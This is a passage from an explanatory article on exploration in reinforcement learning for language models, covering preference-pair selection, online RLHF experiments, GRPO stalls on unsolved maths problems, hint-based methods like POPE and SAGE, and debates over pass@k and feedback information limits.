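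In four of nine cases, the first pair doesn't contain A. The data then don't show how B and C compare with A, so the most optimistic view is that both are far better than A. The model almost stops writing A and keeps comparing B with C, which gives no information about A. Li and Yan proved that, with probability at least 16%, the model stays at least half a point below the best value for up to ½ × exp(R/β) rounds. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this is about 11,000 rounds.

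They also proved a lower bound on how long the weak-opponent problem can delay learning in methods that take one answer in each comparison from the starting model, as XPO does. In their example, the starting model nearly always writes a useless answer worth 0, and two good answers are worth R and R − 2. Both beat the useless answer almost every time. With probability at least 1 in 64, the data don't show which good answer is better for a long time, and the model keeps splitting its answers between the two. If R is 10 and the starting model writes each good answer once in 10,000 attempts, this can last for 10,000 rounds.

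Li and Yan's alternative takes one answer from the current model and the other from the version before it. It also measures optimism against the latest version instead of a fixed mixture. The opponent improves along with the model, and each comparison addresses the difference that the model was uncertain about. Over T rounds, the total loss compared with the best policy grows at most like

T^((β+1)/(β+2))

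apart from factors that depend on the size of the problem. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 0.52, close to the 0.5 of earlier guarantees. At β = 1 it is 0.67. Li and Yan conjecture that this slower rate is the price of avoiding exponential costs. A starting model that strongly favours bad answers also does limited harm. If it writes a much better answer 10,000 times less often than a worse one, the limit on the loss grows only by a factor of about 10,000^0.1, or 2.5, at β = 0.1.

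But the proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, and the limit grows with the length of the list. A language model has so many possible answers that the theorem guarantees little for it. Li and Yan did not test the method in experiments.

### Small gains on Llama models

Exploration bonuses have made less difference in tests than the theory might suggest. Xie and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in three rounds, with another model choosing between the answers. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2, XPO scored 29.4, compared with 27.3 for the same procedure without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues caution that repeated training runs can differ by 3 to 4 points on these benchmarks. Their implementation also differed from the version in the theorem, because the current model wrote both answers and they switched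 off the bonus in the third round.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several methods on the same starting model. Their own method, DEPO, uses the same kind of matrix as the lazy updates in the previous section. It gives a larger bonus to a pair of answers that differ in ways earlier pairs did not.

They also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model. An automatic checker ran both programs and marked the one that passed more tests as preferred. The table shows the results after three rounds. POPO is the routine that SE-POPO repeats in each stage.

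| | AlpacaEval 2 score | Win rate on prompts like those in training | Easy coding problems solved | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no bonus | 36.1 | 72.5% | 57.6% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| XPO | 38.2 | 72.9% | 58.4% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| POPO | 40.1 | 73.2% | 58.2% | 15.0% | 9.2% |
| DEPO | 41.6 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 18.8% | 9.7% |

The bonuses help, but most of the progress comes from repeated rounds of fresh comparisons. The starting model solved 3.8% of medium coding problems. DPO without a bonus raised this to 14.5%, and the best bonus added 4.3 points. These models already produced reasonable answers to many prompts, so the experiments are far from the case where the theory predicts that learning needs exponentially many comparisons.

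The same experiments support the argument about weak opponents. When the current model wrote both answers, Zhang and colleagues measured a final win rate of 92.5% and an average reward of 0.21. When the starting model wrote one of them, the win rate was nearly the same, at 91.7%, but the average reward was only −2.63. The reward shows the difference more clearly because a win rate has little room to rise once nearly every answer wins.

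### Thompson sampling

A developer can have the model write many answers and choose which two a person sees, rather than change what the model writes. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with Gemini Nano, a small language model, in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024). For each prompt, Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate answers, and a selection rule picked two for comparison. The researchers trained the reward model but left the language model unchanged. In the final test, the reward model chose the best of 100 new candidates.

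Choosing answers well requires a measure of the reward model's uncertainty. Dwaracherla and colleagues used an ensemble of ten small networks that took Gemini Nano's internal representation of each answer as input. Each network started from different random parameters, and training penalised it for moving away from those starting values. The networks' predictions therefore converge where there is plenty of data and continue to differ where there is little. The researchers call a reward model that represents uncertainty in this way an *epistemic neural network*.

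After 40,000 comparisons, the ensemble predicted single choices about as well as an ordinary reward model. But it was much better at predicting two choices jointly, which requires estimating how one choice should change the prediction for the next.

The team compared four selection rules:

- *Passive*: show two random answers.
- *Boltzmann*: favour answers to which a single reward model gives high scores.
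- *Infomax*: show the pair for which the networks' predicted preferences vary most. This is the disagreement rule from the backflip experiment.
- *Double Thompson sampling*: pick one network at random and take its favourite answer, then keep picking networks until one has a different favourite.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, chooses each option as often as it seems likely to be the best. If six of the ten networks rank answer A first, three rank B first and one ranks C first, people compare A with B 71% of the time, A with C 22% and B with C 8%. An answer that no network ranks first is almost never shown, even if the networks disagree widely about how bad it is. Infomax might include such an answer in many comparisons, even though the results would not change which answer the system gives.

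Double Thompson sampling worked best, needing only about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive selection achieved with 30,000. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind, probably because it kept selecting pairs of answers whose differences didn't matter. Boltzmann selection was the best of the rules that did not use uncertainty, but was much less efficient than double Thompson sampling.

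To see why uncertainty helps, Dwaracherla and colleagues followed the predictions for one pair of answers, in which the better answer won 57.5% of the time. At some points, the predictions under both double Thompson sampling and Boltzmann selection wrongly favoured the other answer. With double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's range of predictions still included the right verdict, so the result remained uncertain and the prediction eventually became correct. Boltzmann selection doesn't measure uncertainty, and its prediction still favoured the wrong answer after 40,000 comparisons.

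A simulated rater made all the choices, using a reward model built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human comparisons. The model predicted about 75% of people's choices correctly on new data. The saving did not depend on clear-cut answers, because the rater chose at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula. When shown the same pair of answers twice, it picked the same one only 62% of the time on average, which corresponds to a preference of about 75 to 25.

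### Updating the model after every 64 comparisons

In 2026 members of the same team extended the approach to a language model that learns during the experiment. Asghari and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemma model that had been trained on example answers but not on preferences. They tested four methods on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison of answers per prompt.

| Method | Source of the answers | Updates | Choice of pair |
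|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | Once, after all comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | Latest model | From scratch, every 25,600 comparisons | Random |
| Online | Latest model | Small changes, every 64 comparisons | Two random answers out of 16 |
| Information-directed | Latest model | Small changes, every 64 comparisons | The pair out of 16 answers with the most disagreement |

Each online update begins with the reward model, which learns from the 64 new choices. The language model then learns from the reward model's predictions. For an answer Y paired with another answer Y′, the weight on Y in the policy gradient is

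P(Y over Y′) − ½ + ε

where P is the predicted probability that people prefer Y. Without the last term, a pair with a predicted preference of 70% gives the better answer a weight of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. The small positive number ε is the *affirmative nudge*. If ε were 0.05, the weights would be +0.25 and −0.15.

Without this small nudge, the model improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues could avoid the collapse by lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the model, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

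It isn't obvious why adding a constant should help. A constant weight contributes nothing to the expected update when answers are sampled directly from the policy. But most pairs in these updates combine the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 answers, or the second-highest and second-lowest, so the constant may not cancel out. A plausible explanation is that equally strong negative weights push probability away from bad answers without determining where it should go, and that the constant keeps more of it on answers the model already writes.

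Another difference is that the penalty for moving away compares the model with a running average of its own recent parameters instead of the fixed starting model. This slows each step but lets the model change a lot over many steps.

The updates require extra computation but no extra labels. For every 64 comparisons, the language model writes 16 answers to each of the 64 prompts and to each of 64 other prompts whose answers nobody judges. The rater sees 128 of these 2,048 answers.

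### Information-directed choice

The information-directed method adds 100 small networks to the reward model. Each has a part with fixed random parameters and a part that learns. The random part makes the networks' outputs differ on unfamiliar answers, and the learning part brings the outputs closer as labels accumulate. Together, the networks add less than 5% to the number of parameters.

Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs, and the program sends the rater the pair on which the networks disagree most. For example, one prompt asks whether a comment about water intake is positive or negative. The networks disagree least on "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. They disagree most on "positive" and "Neutral.", which differ in meaning, so the rater's choice between them is informative.

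This rule is essentially infomax, which did worse than double Thompson sampling in 2024. The four-way comparison doesn't include double Thompson sampling, so we don't know whether it would have done even better. Infomax may waste fewer questions when the language model improves, because obviously bad answers gradually disappear from the candidates. In 2024, Gemini Nano never changed, so it kept producing such answers.

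The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. If each label took a person three minutes, labeling time would fall from 10,000 hours to about 1,000.

### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also projected how the saving would grow. They fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of both methods, where n is the number of labels and a and b are adjustable constants. Extended to a million labels, the curves suggest that the information-directed method would match offline training on a billion. This 1,000-fold gain is an extrapolation. It extends the information-directed curve to 5 times the largest number of labels in the experiment, and the offline curve to 5,000 times.

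The projection is sensitive to the fitted constants. Under this formula, for the gain to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the information-directed method as for offline training. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

The formula also assumes that the win rate keeps rising towards 100%. In the 2024 experiment, the curves for all four selection rules flattened, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward model. The 2026 reward model is much larger and all of its parameters are trainable, so its curve may flatten much later, though possibly still before a million labels. At three minutes each, a billion human labels would take 50 million hours, so nobody is likely to check the offline half of the projection with real people.

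### A program in place of the raters

The simulated rater in the Gemma experiments was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues chose a model much larger than Gemma so that its preferences would be hard for Gemma to learn, as human preferences are.

The simulated rater that provided the training feedback also determined the final win rates, although the test prompts were new. If the language model had learned to exploit a quirk of that rater, this would have counted as progress. A test with human evaluators would show how much of the improvement people can see.

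Unlike people, the simulated rater also follows exactly the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumes. It doesn't get tired, or change its standards as the model improves, as the trainers of the virtual dog did. The selection rule avoids pairs of answers that mean the same thing, which should help human raters, but it might favour long or technical answers that are hard for them to compare.

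The program's speed is easier to replace. Twenty thousand labels make 313 batches of 64. If 64 people each rated one pair at the same time, the ratings would take about 16 hours in total, plus the computation between batches. The developer would need all 64 raters to be available at once, and each batch would have to wait for the slowest of them. If the developer collected labels in weekly rounds instead, 313 updates would take six years.

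### How much of the gain comes from exploration?

The tenfold saving comes from several changes together, and Asghari and colleagues don't say how much each contributed. They report that online updating and choosing informative pairs each made a large difference.

The experiments isolate the effect of choosing different pairs fairly well. The online and information-directed methods differ in how they choose the pair and in the shape of the reward model's final layers. The more complex final layers did not improve any of the other methods, so they are unlikely to explain the gain. The 100 extra networks don't change the rest of the reward model, and they mainly affect training through the pairs they select.

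The effect of online updating is harder to isolate because moving from offline to online training changes more than the timing. The online method also uses the nudge and trains on the best and worst of 16 answers, while the offline method trains on random pairs. Choosing extreme pairs takes more computation but no more labels, so offline training might have benefited from it too. The reward model also matters. When Asghari and colleagues updated the language model directly from the choices, as DPO does, it did better than with offline training but much worse than with their online method.

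The 2024 experiment separates exploration from updating more clearly, because the language model stayed fixed and every method updated its reward model after each batch of 32 comparisons. The selection rule alone reduced the number of labels needed by about 90%. Earlier work on summaries and on other language models had found no consistent benefit from choosing which questions to ask, so the reduction probably depends on good uncertainty estimates and many candidates to choose from.

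Both experiments reduced the number of labels needed by making better use of each one. They helped less with answers that the model hardly ever writes. With 16 candidates per prompt instead of two, an answer with a probability of 1 in 22,026 first appears after about 1,400 prompts instead of 11,000. Even then, the rater sees it only if the networks disagree about it enough. An answer with a probability of 1 in 485 million still takes about 30 million prompts to appear.

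## Mathematics problems that a model never solves in training

When a language model trains on mathematics problems, an automatic checker can compare its final answers with an answer key, so training doesn't have to wait for a person to judge them. But as in Verma's first serious run, training still stalls on problems the model never solves.

Problems that a model never solves in training are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a language model with 4 billion parameters, 32 attempts at each problem in the training set DAPO-MATH-17K. The model solved fewer than half of the problems.

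### Groups without a correct attempt

Many developers train such models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a form of group-based training whose baseline is the average reward over several attempts at the same problem. Many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning*, write the weight of attempt i in the update as

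A_i = (R_i − m) / (s + ε)

where R_i is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, m is the group's average reward, s is the standard deviation of its rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If 8 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean m and standard deviation s are both 0.5, so correct attempts get a weight of +1 and wrong ones get −1. If only one is correct, it gets +3.9 and the others get −0.26 each, so a rare success has a strong effect. If none is correct, every weight is 0.

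GRPO therefore learns from a problem only when the group contains both correct and wrong attempts. If the model solves the problem with probability p and makes G attempts, the chance of such a mixed group is

1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that a group of G attempts contains at least one success is about G × p when p is small. With a success rate of 1%, 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the first success takes about 625 groups on average, which means 625 passes through the training data if each problem appears once per pass.

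Larger groups of attempts would help, but they take more compute. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 10,000 attempts on average needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. At up to 16,384 tokens each, the limit in Qu and colleagues' training, those attempts could use almost 500 million tokens for a single problem.

Progress can be slow even after the first success. GRPO usually stops raising a token's probability once it has risen by a set percentage in one update. With a limit of 28%, which Qu and colleagues used in some of their runs, raising a token's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 16 updates. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) points out that easy problems provide such updates all the time, while a hard problem provides one only when the model happens to solve it again.

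A model can thus make no visible progress on a hard problem for many training steps and then suddenly solve it. Until then every reward is 0, so the rewards don't show which problems the model is close to solving. *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?* (2026) found that in failed attempts at problems the model later solved, the model's uncertainty about the next token was concentrated near the beginning of its answers.

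Many training systems discard groups in which all rewards are equal and sample other problems instead. This avoids wasted updates, but Liao and colleagues note that it biases training towards easier problems.

### Gains on problems the model can already solve

An average score can hide this tilt. *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs* (Noukhovitch, 2026) analysed the training of Olmo 3.1 RL-Zero, an open model that learns mathematics by reinforcement learning without first imitating worked solutions. The model's score rose on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME, an American school competition. The paper split these questions by the model's success rate before training. The model had failed all 32 attempts at each "hard" question, and had solved the "medium" questions 3.8% of the time and the "easy" ones 22.7%.

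Most of the improvement came from the easy questions. At the end of training, the model still failed all 32 attempts at most of the hard ones. Noukhovitch calls this the *Matthew effect*, after the biblical line that those who have will be given more.

A simplified calculation shows why this is likely even if the problems don't affect each other. Suppose each problem has its own adjustable number, the log-odds of success, which sets how often the model solves it. With large groups, GRPO then raises the success rate p at a speed proportional to (p × (1 − p))^1.5. A success rate of 22.7% initially rises about ten times as fast as one of 3.8%, and a success rate of 0% doesn't rise at all.

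Noukhovitch's method, Never Give Up, is meant to keep the model training on the hard problems. He applies it to mathematics and code, and adjusts it for systems in which slightly outdated versions of the model generate the attempts.

### Why randomness and easy problems fell short

Qu and colleagues first tried several standard remedies on problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 128 times in a row, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. The high token limit matters because a problem can look unsolvable when the model has merely run out of tokens.

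A model may fail a problem 128 times and still be able to solve it. If its success rate is 1% per attempt, it has a 28% chance of failing all 128. When Qu and colleagues tested the untrained model again, it solved 7.4% of the selected problems within 16 attempts. This figure is its *pass@16*, where pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

To make the model explore more, Qu and colleagues added an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more possible next tokens. Its choices soon became so random that it never recovered, and the number of problems it could solve stayed close to the number under ordinary training.

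Letting each update raise probabilities further, so that rare successes count for more, had a similar effect. Qu and colleagues explain that a single update on an unusual solution makes the model less likely to choose its usual tokens, but is too small to teach it the new solution. Choosing tokens at random is also an inefficient way to look for a new idea in a solution thousands of tokens long. In Montezuma's Revenge, random actions likewise disrupted the agent's route to unexplored rooms.

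They also tried rewarding the model for pass@k directly, which encourages variety among its attempts. But a group with no correct attempt still earns no reward. In groups with a correct attempt, the wrong attempts also get some credit, which weakens the signal. Results got worse as k increased.

Finally, they mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones that the model solved about 30% of the time, hoping that skills would carry over. The model solved more hard problems early on but levelled off below the result of training on hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a 60% success rate gave even worse results.

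Qu and colleagues blame *ray interference*, in which training keeps improving what already earns rewards at the expense of everything else. The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update for one can make it less likely to solve another. To isolate the effect, they trained the model on two problems, one easy and one hard. The easy problem greatly delayed success on the hard one when the two were unrelated, and delayed it less when they were closely related. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes similar interference in a smaller mathematics model, whose pass@k at large k fell steadily during GRPO training.

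Prakash and Buvanesh got stalled training to progress by adding easier problems, which seems to contradict this finding. But their easy star graphs required the same procedure as the hard one, and even then only some sizes helped. Competition problems vary much more in the ideas they need. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a study of difficult coding problems, similarly found that loosely related easier tasks don't reliably help.

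### The opening of a human solution

Qu and colleagues' own method, *Privileged On-Policy Exploration* (POPE), gives the model the beginning of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, they cut the solution at several evenly spaced points and look for the shortest opening from which the untrained model reaches the right answer at least once. If no opening works, they pick a random one that covers less than a quarter of the solution.

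The model then gets the problem and the opening, with an instruction to study the opening and complete the solution. The same problem also appears without the opening, and the training data contain equal numbers of the two kinds of prompt. GRPO trains the model on its own attempts as usual. The human text appears only in the prompt, so the model is not trained to reproduce it.

POPE resembles Salimans and Chen's method for Montezuma's Revenge, which restarts the agent from points along a demonstration, but POPE doesn't gradually move the starting point back. The model has to learn to solve the whole problem by practicing with one fixed opening and by attempting the problem unaided.

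The combination lock shows part of how this can work. Suppose an agent is given the first six of ten choices and learns the other four. It can then open the lock without help by guessing only the first six, which succeeds once in 4,096 attempts instead of once in about a million.

Qu and colleagues argue that language models can do better because they revisit earlier steps as they reason. While completing a solution, a model may rederive or question part of the opening. It then practises from points nearer the beginning, which it is more likely to reach by itself. If the agent at the lock also worked out choices four to six in this way, it would have only three left to guess and would succeed unaided once in 64 tries.

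They tested this explanation by changing the instruction to tell the model not to repeat, paraphrase or mention anything in the opening. The model then solved more problems when given the opening but did worse without it. In one example, the model trained with the usual instruction reused ideas from the opening when solving the problem without it, while the model trained with the new instruction took a different approach.

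The table compares training with and without openings. The "hard" columns show how the model did on its hard training problems without help. HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, and is usually harder than AIME.

| Training problems | Hard, pass@1 | Hard, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% | 29.1% |
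| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% | 31.0% |
| Hard, with openings | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% | 37.8% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% | 37.2% |
| Hard, with openings, and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% | 38.1% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| Hard, with openings, and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% | 40.5% |

Ordinary training on the hard problems raised pass@1 from 0.6% to 13.6%. This was far from a complete stall, probably because the model could already solve some of these problems occasionally. The openings added only 2 points to pass@1 but almost 10 to pass@16, so they mainly increased the number of problems the model could solve at least once in 16 attempts.

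The openings helped most when easy problems dominated the training data. With 1,000 easy problems, pass@1 on the hard ones was 2.2% without openings and 14.0% with them. Dilution may explain part of the low score without openings, since only a fifth of the problems were hard. The openings helped less on new problems, raising the HMMT score by 3.4 points and the AIME score by 0.1 in the same comparison.

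Imitating the human solutions worked badly. After training on them in full, the model had a pass@1 of 2.0% on the hard problems, and its AIME score dropped from 48.1% to 33.9%. Razin and colleagues had found that a short phase of imitation could overcome vanishing gradients in other text tasks, but here the human solutions differed too much from the model's own reasoning. Training it to copy them closely made it memorise them, and stopping earlier left it unable to write reliably in either the human style or its own.

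POPE doesn't need a person during training, but somebody must have solved each hard problem beforehand. Most collections of training problems already include human solutions. Qu and colleagues expect that openings won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires.

### Hints that the model writes for itself

A model can be given a short hint instead of the opening of a solution. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds a previously written hint to any problem on which all attempts have failed, then lets the model try again. Hints written by the model itself helped, and hints from a teacher model helped more.

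Liao and colleagues' method, SAGE, also has the model write its own hints, but the model does so by condensing a reference solution into a plan. The model first attempts the problem without a hint. If every attempt in the group fails, it tries again with a hint, and the hints become more detailed until an attempt succeeds or the hints reach the most detailed level. After training, the model works without hints.

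A hint can also give away so much that every attempt succeeds, in which case the rewards are equal again and the update is 0. A group of attempts is most likely to include both successes and failures when the model succeeds half the time. For a group of eight, the chance is 99% at that success rate, compared with 8% at a success rate of 1% or 99%.

Alternating between vague and detailed hints doesn't solve this. Suppose the model's success rate is 5% with one hint and 95% with another. The average is 50%, but each hint produces a mixed group only 34% of the time. SAGE therefore uses a single hint per problem in each pass and adjusts its level of detail based on the model's results.

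The model also improves during training, so a hint that was right at the start may later be too strong. Liao and colleagues had the current version of the model write new hints as it learned. They tested this on 4,500 problems that a model had never solved in earlier training. The new hints worked better than both hints fixed at the start and hints from a stronger outside model. This differs from the 2025 result, in which a teacher's hints were best. A possible reason is that a stronger model writes good hints but doesn't adapt them to what the learner can currently do.

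On six benchmarks, SAGE beat ordinary GRPO by an average of 1.2 to 2.0 points, depending on the model. It also required more computation, because it makes further attempts when a group fails.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found no clear benefit from such help in a small experiment with physics problems. He trained an 8-billion-parameter model on problems that it almost never solved, and supplied the physical set-up of each problem in five ways. The help changed the model's behaviour during training, but none of the five ways was shown to work better than ordinary reinforcement learning on new problems.

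### Did the starting model already have the solutions?

If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 60%, the model becomes much more useful, but it could already solve the problem before. Pass@k with a large k is a way to test for this. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, this is 15% for 16 attempts and 92% for 256.

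In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues used this test to compare models before and after reinforcement learning, across several model families, sizes and training algorithms. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models did better with hundreds of attempts. According to Yang, at most 1% of the problems in two mathematics benchmarks were solved only by the trained model, even with up to 1,024 attempts.

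Suppose the starting model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Averaged over the two problems, the trained model has a higher pass@1 than the starting model (45% versus 15.5%) but a lower pass@256 (50% versus 96%).

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right after reinforcement learning but had got wrong before it, when always choosing the most likely next token. With random sampling, the model from before training solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training produced a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

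Pass@k has weaknesses as a test of new abilities. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of Yue and colleagues' paper pointed out that a large k favours a model with varied answers, even if the other model has learned something new. A model's score also falls if it learns to solve one problem but can no longer solve two others. And when k is very large, lucky guesses can raise the score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time.

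Yang avoided large k. He compared 20 released models with the ones they had started from, using eight attempts per problem, and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- *Finishing*: the model reaches an answer before it runs out of tokens more often.
- *Reliability*: the answers it reaches are correct more often.
- *Reach*: the trained model solves problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong.

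A model with a 10% success rate on a problem fails all eight attempts 43% of the time, so many apparent gains in the range of problems a model can solve are luck. Yang corrected for this by subtracting the starting model's score on problems where the trained model failed all eight attempts.

Sixteen of the models had trained with token limits that their starting models rarely hit. On physics problems, these models gained an average of 3.2 points from reliability and 0.2 from finishing. The four models with tighter limits gained 7.8 points from finishing and 0.2 from reliability. The starting models could solve many of the problems behind the finishing gains if they had more tokens. On one set, the trained models scored 68% with 4,000 tokens and the starting models scored 44%, but the starting models reached 80% with 64,000 tokens.

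Reach on physics averaged only 0.3 points, and no model exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics sets. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five still counted after more attempts or a reading of the solutions.

### Shortcuts in an artificial grammar

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe reached a different conclusion in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (July 2026). Researchers rarely know what a language model has seen in its vast training data, so they trained a small one from scratch on an artificial grammar. The grammar's rules replace a group of letters with a single letter, or the reverse. For example, one rule turns "ae" into "c" and another turns "bc" into "a". The model first learned from chains of these single steps.

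In the reinforcement learning stage, the model had to reduce a long string to a particular letter, using at most 256 tokens. It earned a reward of 1 if its steps had the right format and ended with that letter, and 0 otherwise. At difficulty 1, the shortest solution in single steps fits within the token limit. Each higher level adds one more step, so from level 2 onwards such a solution no longer fits and the model can succeed only by finding a shorter method.

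Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the starting model 1,024 attempts at each of 80 new problems, 16 per level. It solved ten problems at level 1, three at level 2, one at level 3, and none at levels 4 and 5. After GRPO training on only levels 1 to 3, the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts.

Every step either follows known rules or breaks them, so the researchers could check how the model solved the problems. At first it got better at single steps. After about 5,000 training iterations, it increasingly combined steps, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". This shortcut is valid because the rules turn "bae" into "bc" and then "bc" into "a". By about iteration 12,500, combined steps outnumbered single steps. The model also kept reusing the shortcuts it had found.

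Imitating the model's own successful attempts worked less well. This method improved faster at first but then levelled off, and it left the model with many invalid shortcuts. The difference follows from the GRPO weights. Suppose a group of G attempts contains n successes, and a certain shortcut appears in k₊ successful attempts and k₋ failed ones. Adding up the weights of all attempts that contain it gives a total proportional to

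k₊ / n − k₋ / (G − n)

If an invalid shortcut appears in 1 of 4 successes and 6 of 12 failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so GRPO discourages it. Imitation trains only on the successes, so it teaches the shortcut from the one that contains it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify Boolean circuits, which are networks of logical operations. The trained model found valid short solutions in 16 attempts that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. Its shortcuts also worked with new variables and on a type of problem that had never required them in training.

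### What could explain the disagreement

The studies partly disagree about what counts as new. In the grammar, level 2 and above are hard because the ordinary step-by-step solution doesn't fit within 256 tokens. Yang counts a gain as reach only if the starting model finished all its attempts, so he would probably classify much of the improvement in the grammar as finishing. The test with 1,024 attempts kept the same token limit, so it doesn't show whether the starting model could solve these problems step by step with a higher limit. But the starting model's initial training contained no combined steps, so the shortcuts were a new method even if the problems were already within its reach.

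The training problems also differed. The grammar problems all use the same rules, so the model can discover a shortcut on a level 1 problem, which it sometimes solves even without the shortcut, and then use it on a harder one. The models in Yang's study trained on varied competition problems, where solving one may help little with the next and can even interfere with it.

The starting models also differed in how much room they had to improve. Yang's models had already learned long reasoning by imitating stronger models or through other training. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, argue that when a model already knows a domain well, forgetting can hide its gains on hard problems. They showed the effect in an image classifier that was first trained on many examples of some classes and few of others, then trained with GRPO using a reward of 1 for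 the right class and 0 otherwise.

Training the network on the common classes lowered its pass@k, while training on the rare classes raised it at first. With longer training on the rare classes, pass@k fell again because the network forgot the common ones. A network that started GRPO training from random parameters showed no such decline. A model has little to forget in an unfamiliar domain, so what it learns from hard problems is easier to see in its pass@k.

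The length of training may matter too. NVIDIA reports that its ProRL v2 training kept raising pass@k for more than 3,000 steps, on tasks that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. Yang's analysis includes this model and attributes its whole gain on physics, at the model's own token limit, to finishing answers. The findings are compatible because NVIDIA measured pass@k on mathematics, code and puzzles, whereas Yang broke down a gain in pass@1 on physics. For the hard coding problems in *RL Grokking Recipe*, sudden success could take hundreds or even thousands of training steps per problem, so they would have looked unsolvable in a shorter run.

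## Long tasks judged once, at the end

A language model usually finishes an attempt at a mathematics problem within minutes. When it works as an agent, running commands, editing files and reading the results to repair a large program or carry out an experiment, a task can take hours. Often only a test at the end shows whether the agent succeeded. The feedback is late and rare because the agent makes thousands of decisions over those hours and gets only one result at the end.

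### How much a verdict can reveal

If an agent succeeds with probability p, finding out whether it passed or failed provides on average at most

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist, uses this formula to compare reinforcement learning with pretraining. The table applies it to attempts that take 8 hours each.

| Success rate | Most information per verdict | Attempts per bit | Agent time per bit |
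|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 | 8 hours |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 2.1 | 17 hours |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 12 | 4 days |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 88 | 29 days |

A verdict is most informative when it is hardest to predict, so a success rate of 99% is as bad as one of 1%.

Pretraining provides feedback on every token. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Toby Ord of Oxford University puts the maximum at about 16 bits per token, the information needed to pick one token out of 50,000 to 100,000. The figure falls to about 3 bits later in training, when the model can predict most tokens fairly well. Reasoning models in 2025 wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, so a pass/fail verdict gave them less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. Ord guesses that long agent tasks take a million tokens per attempt. The same amount of pretraining text would provide about 3 million bits.

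Patel adds that a weak model is even worse off. Suppose it picks a one-word answer at random from a vocabulary of 100,000. It gains 16.6 bits if the training data contain the right word, but an average of only 0.00018 bits if it learns just whether its guess was right. By the power laws that describe pretraining, each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. Going from 1 in 100,000 to certainty takes five such improvements, and only in the last does the success rate reach the range where right-or-wrong feedback can provide half a bit or more.

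Updates are also erratic when success is rare. With a success rate of 1%, a batch of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of no successes, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more.

These figures are upper limits, and Ord points out that a model may learn less from either kind of training. Bits also differ in value. It is nearly always useful to know whether an agent completed its task, but the exact wording of a hasty forum comment hardly matters.

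### How many updates fit in a year

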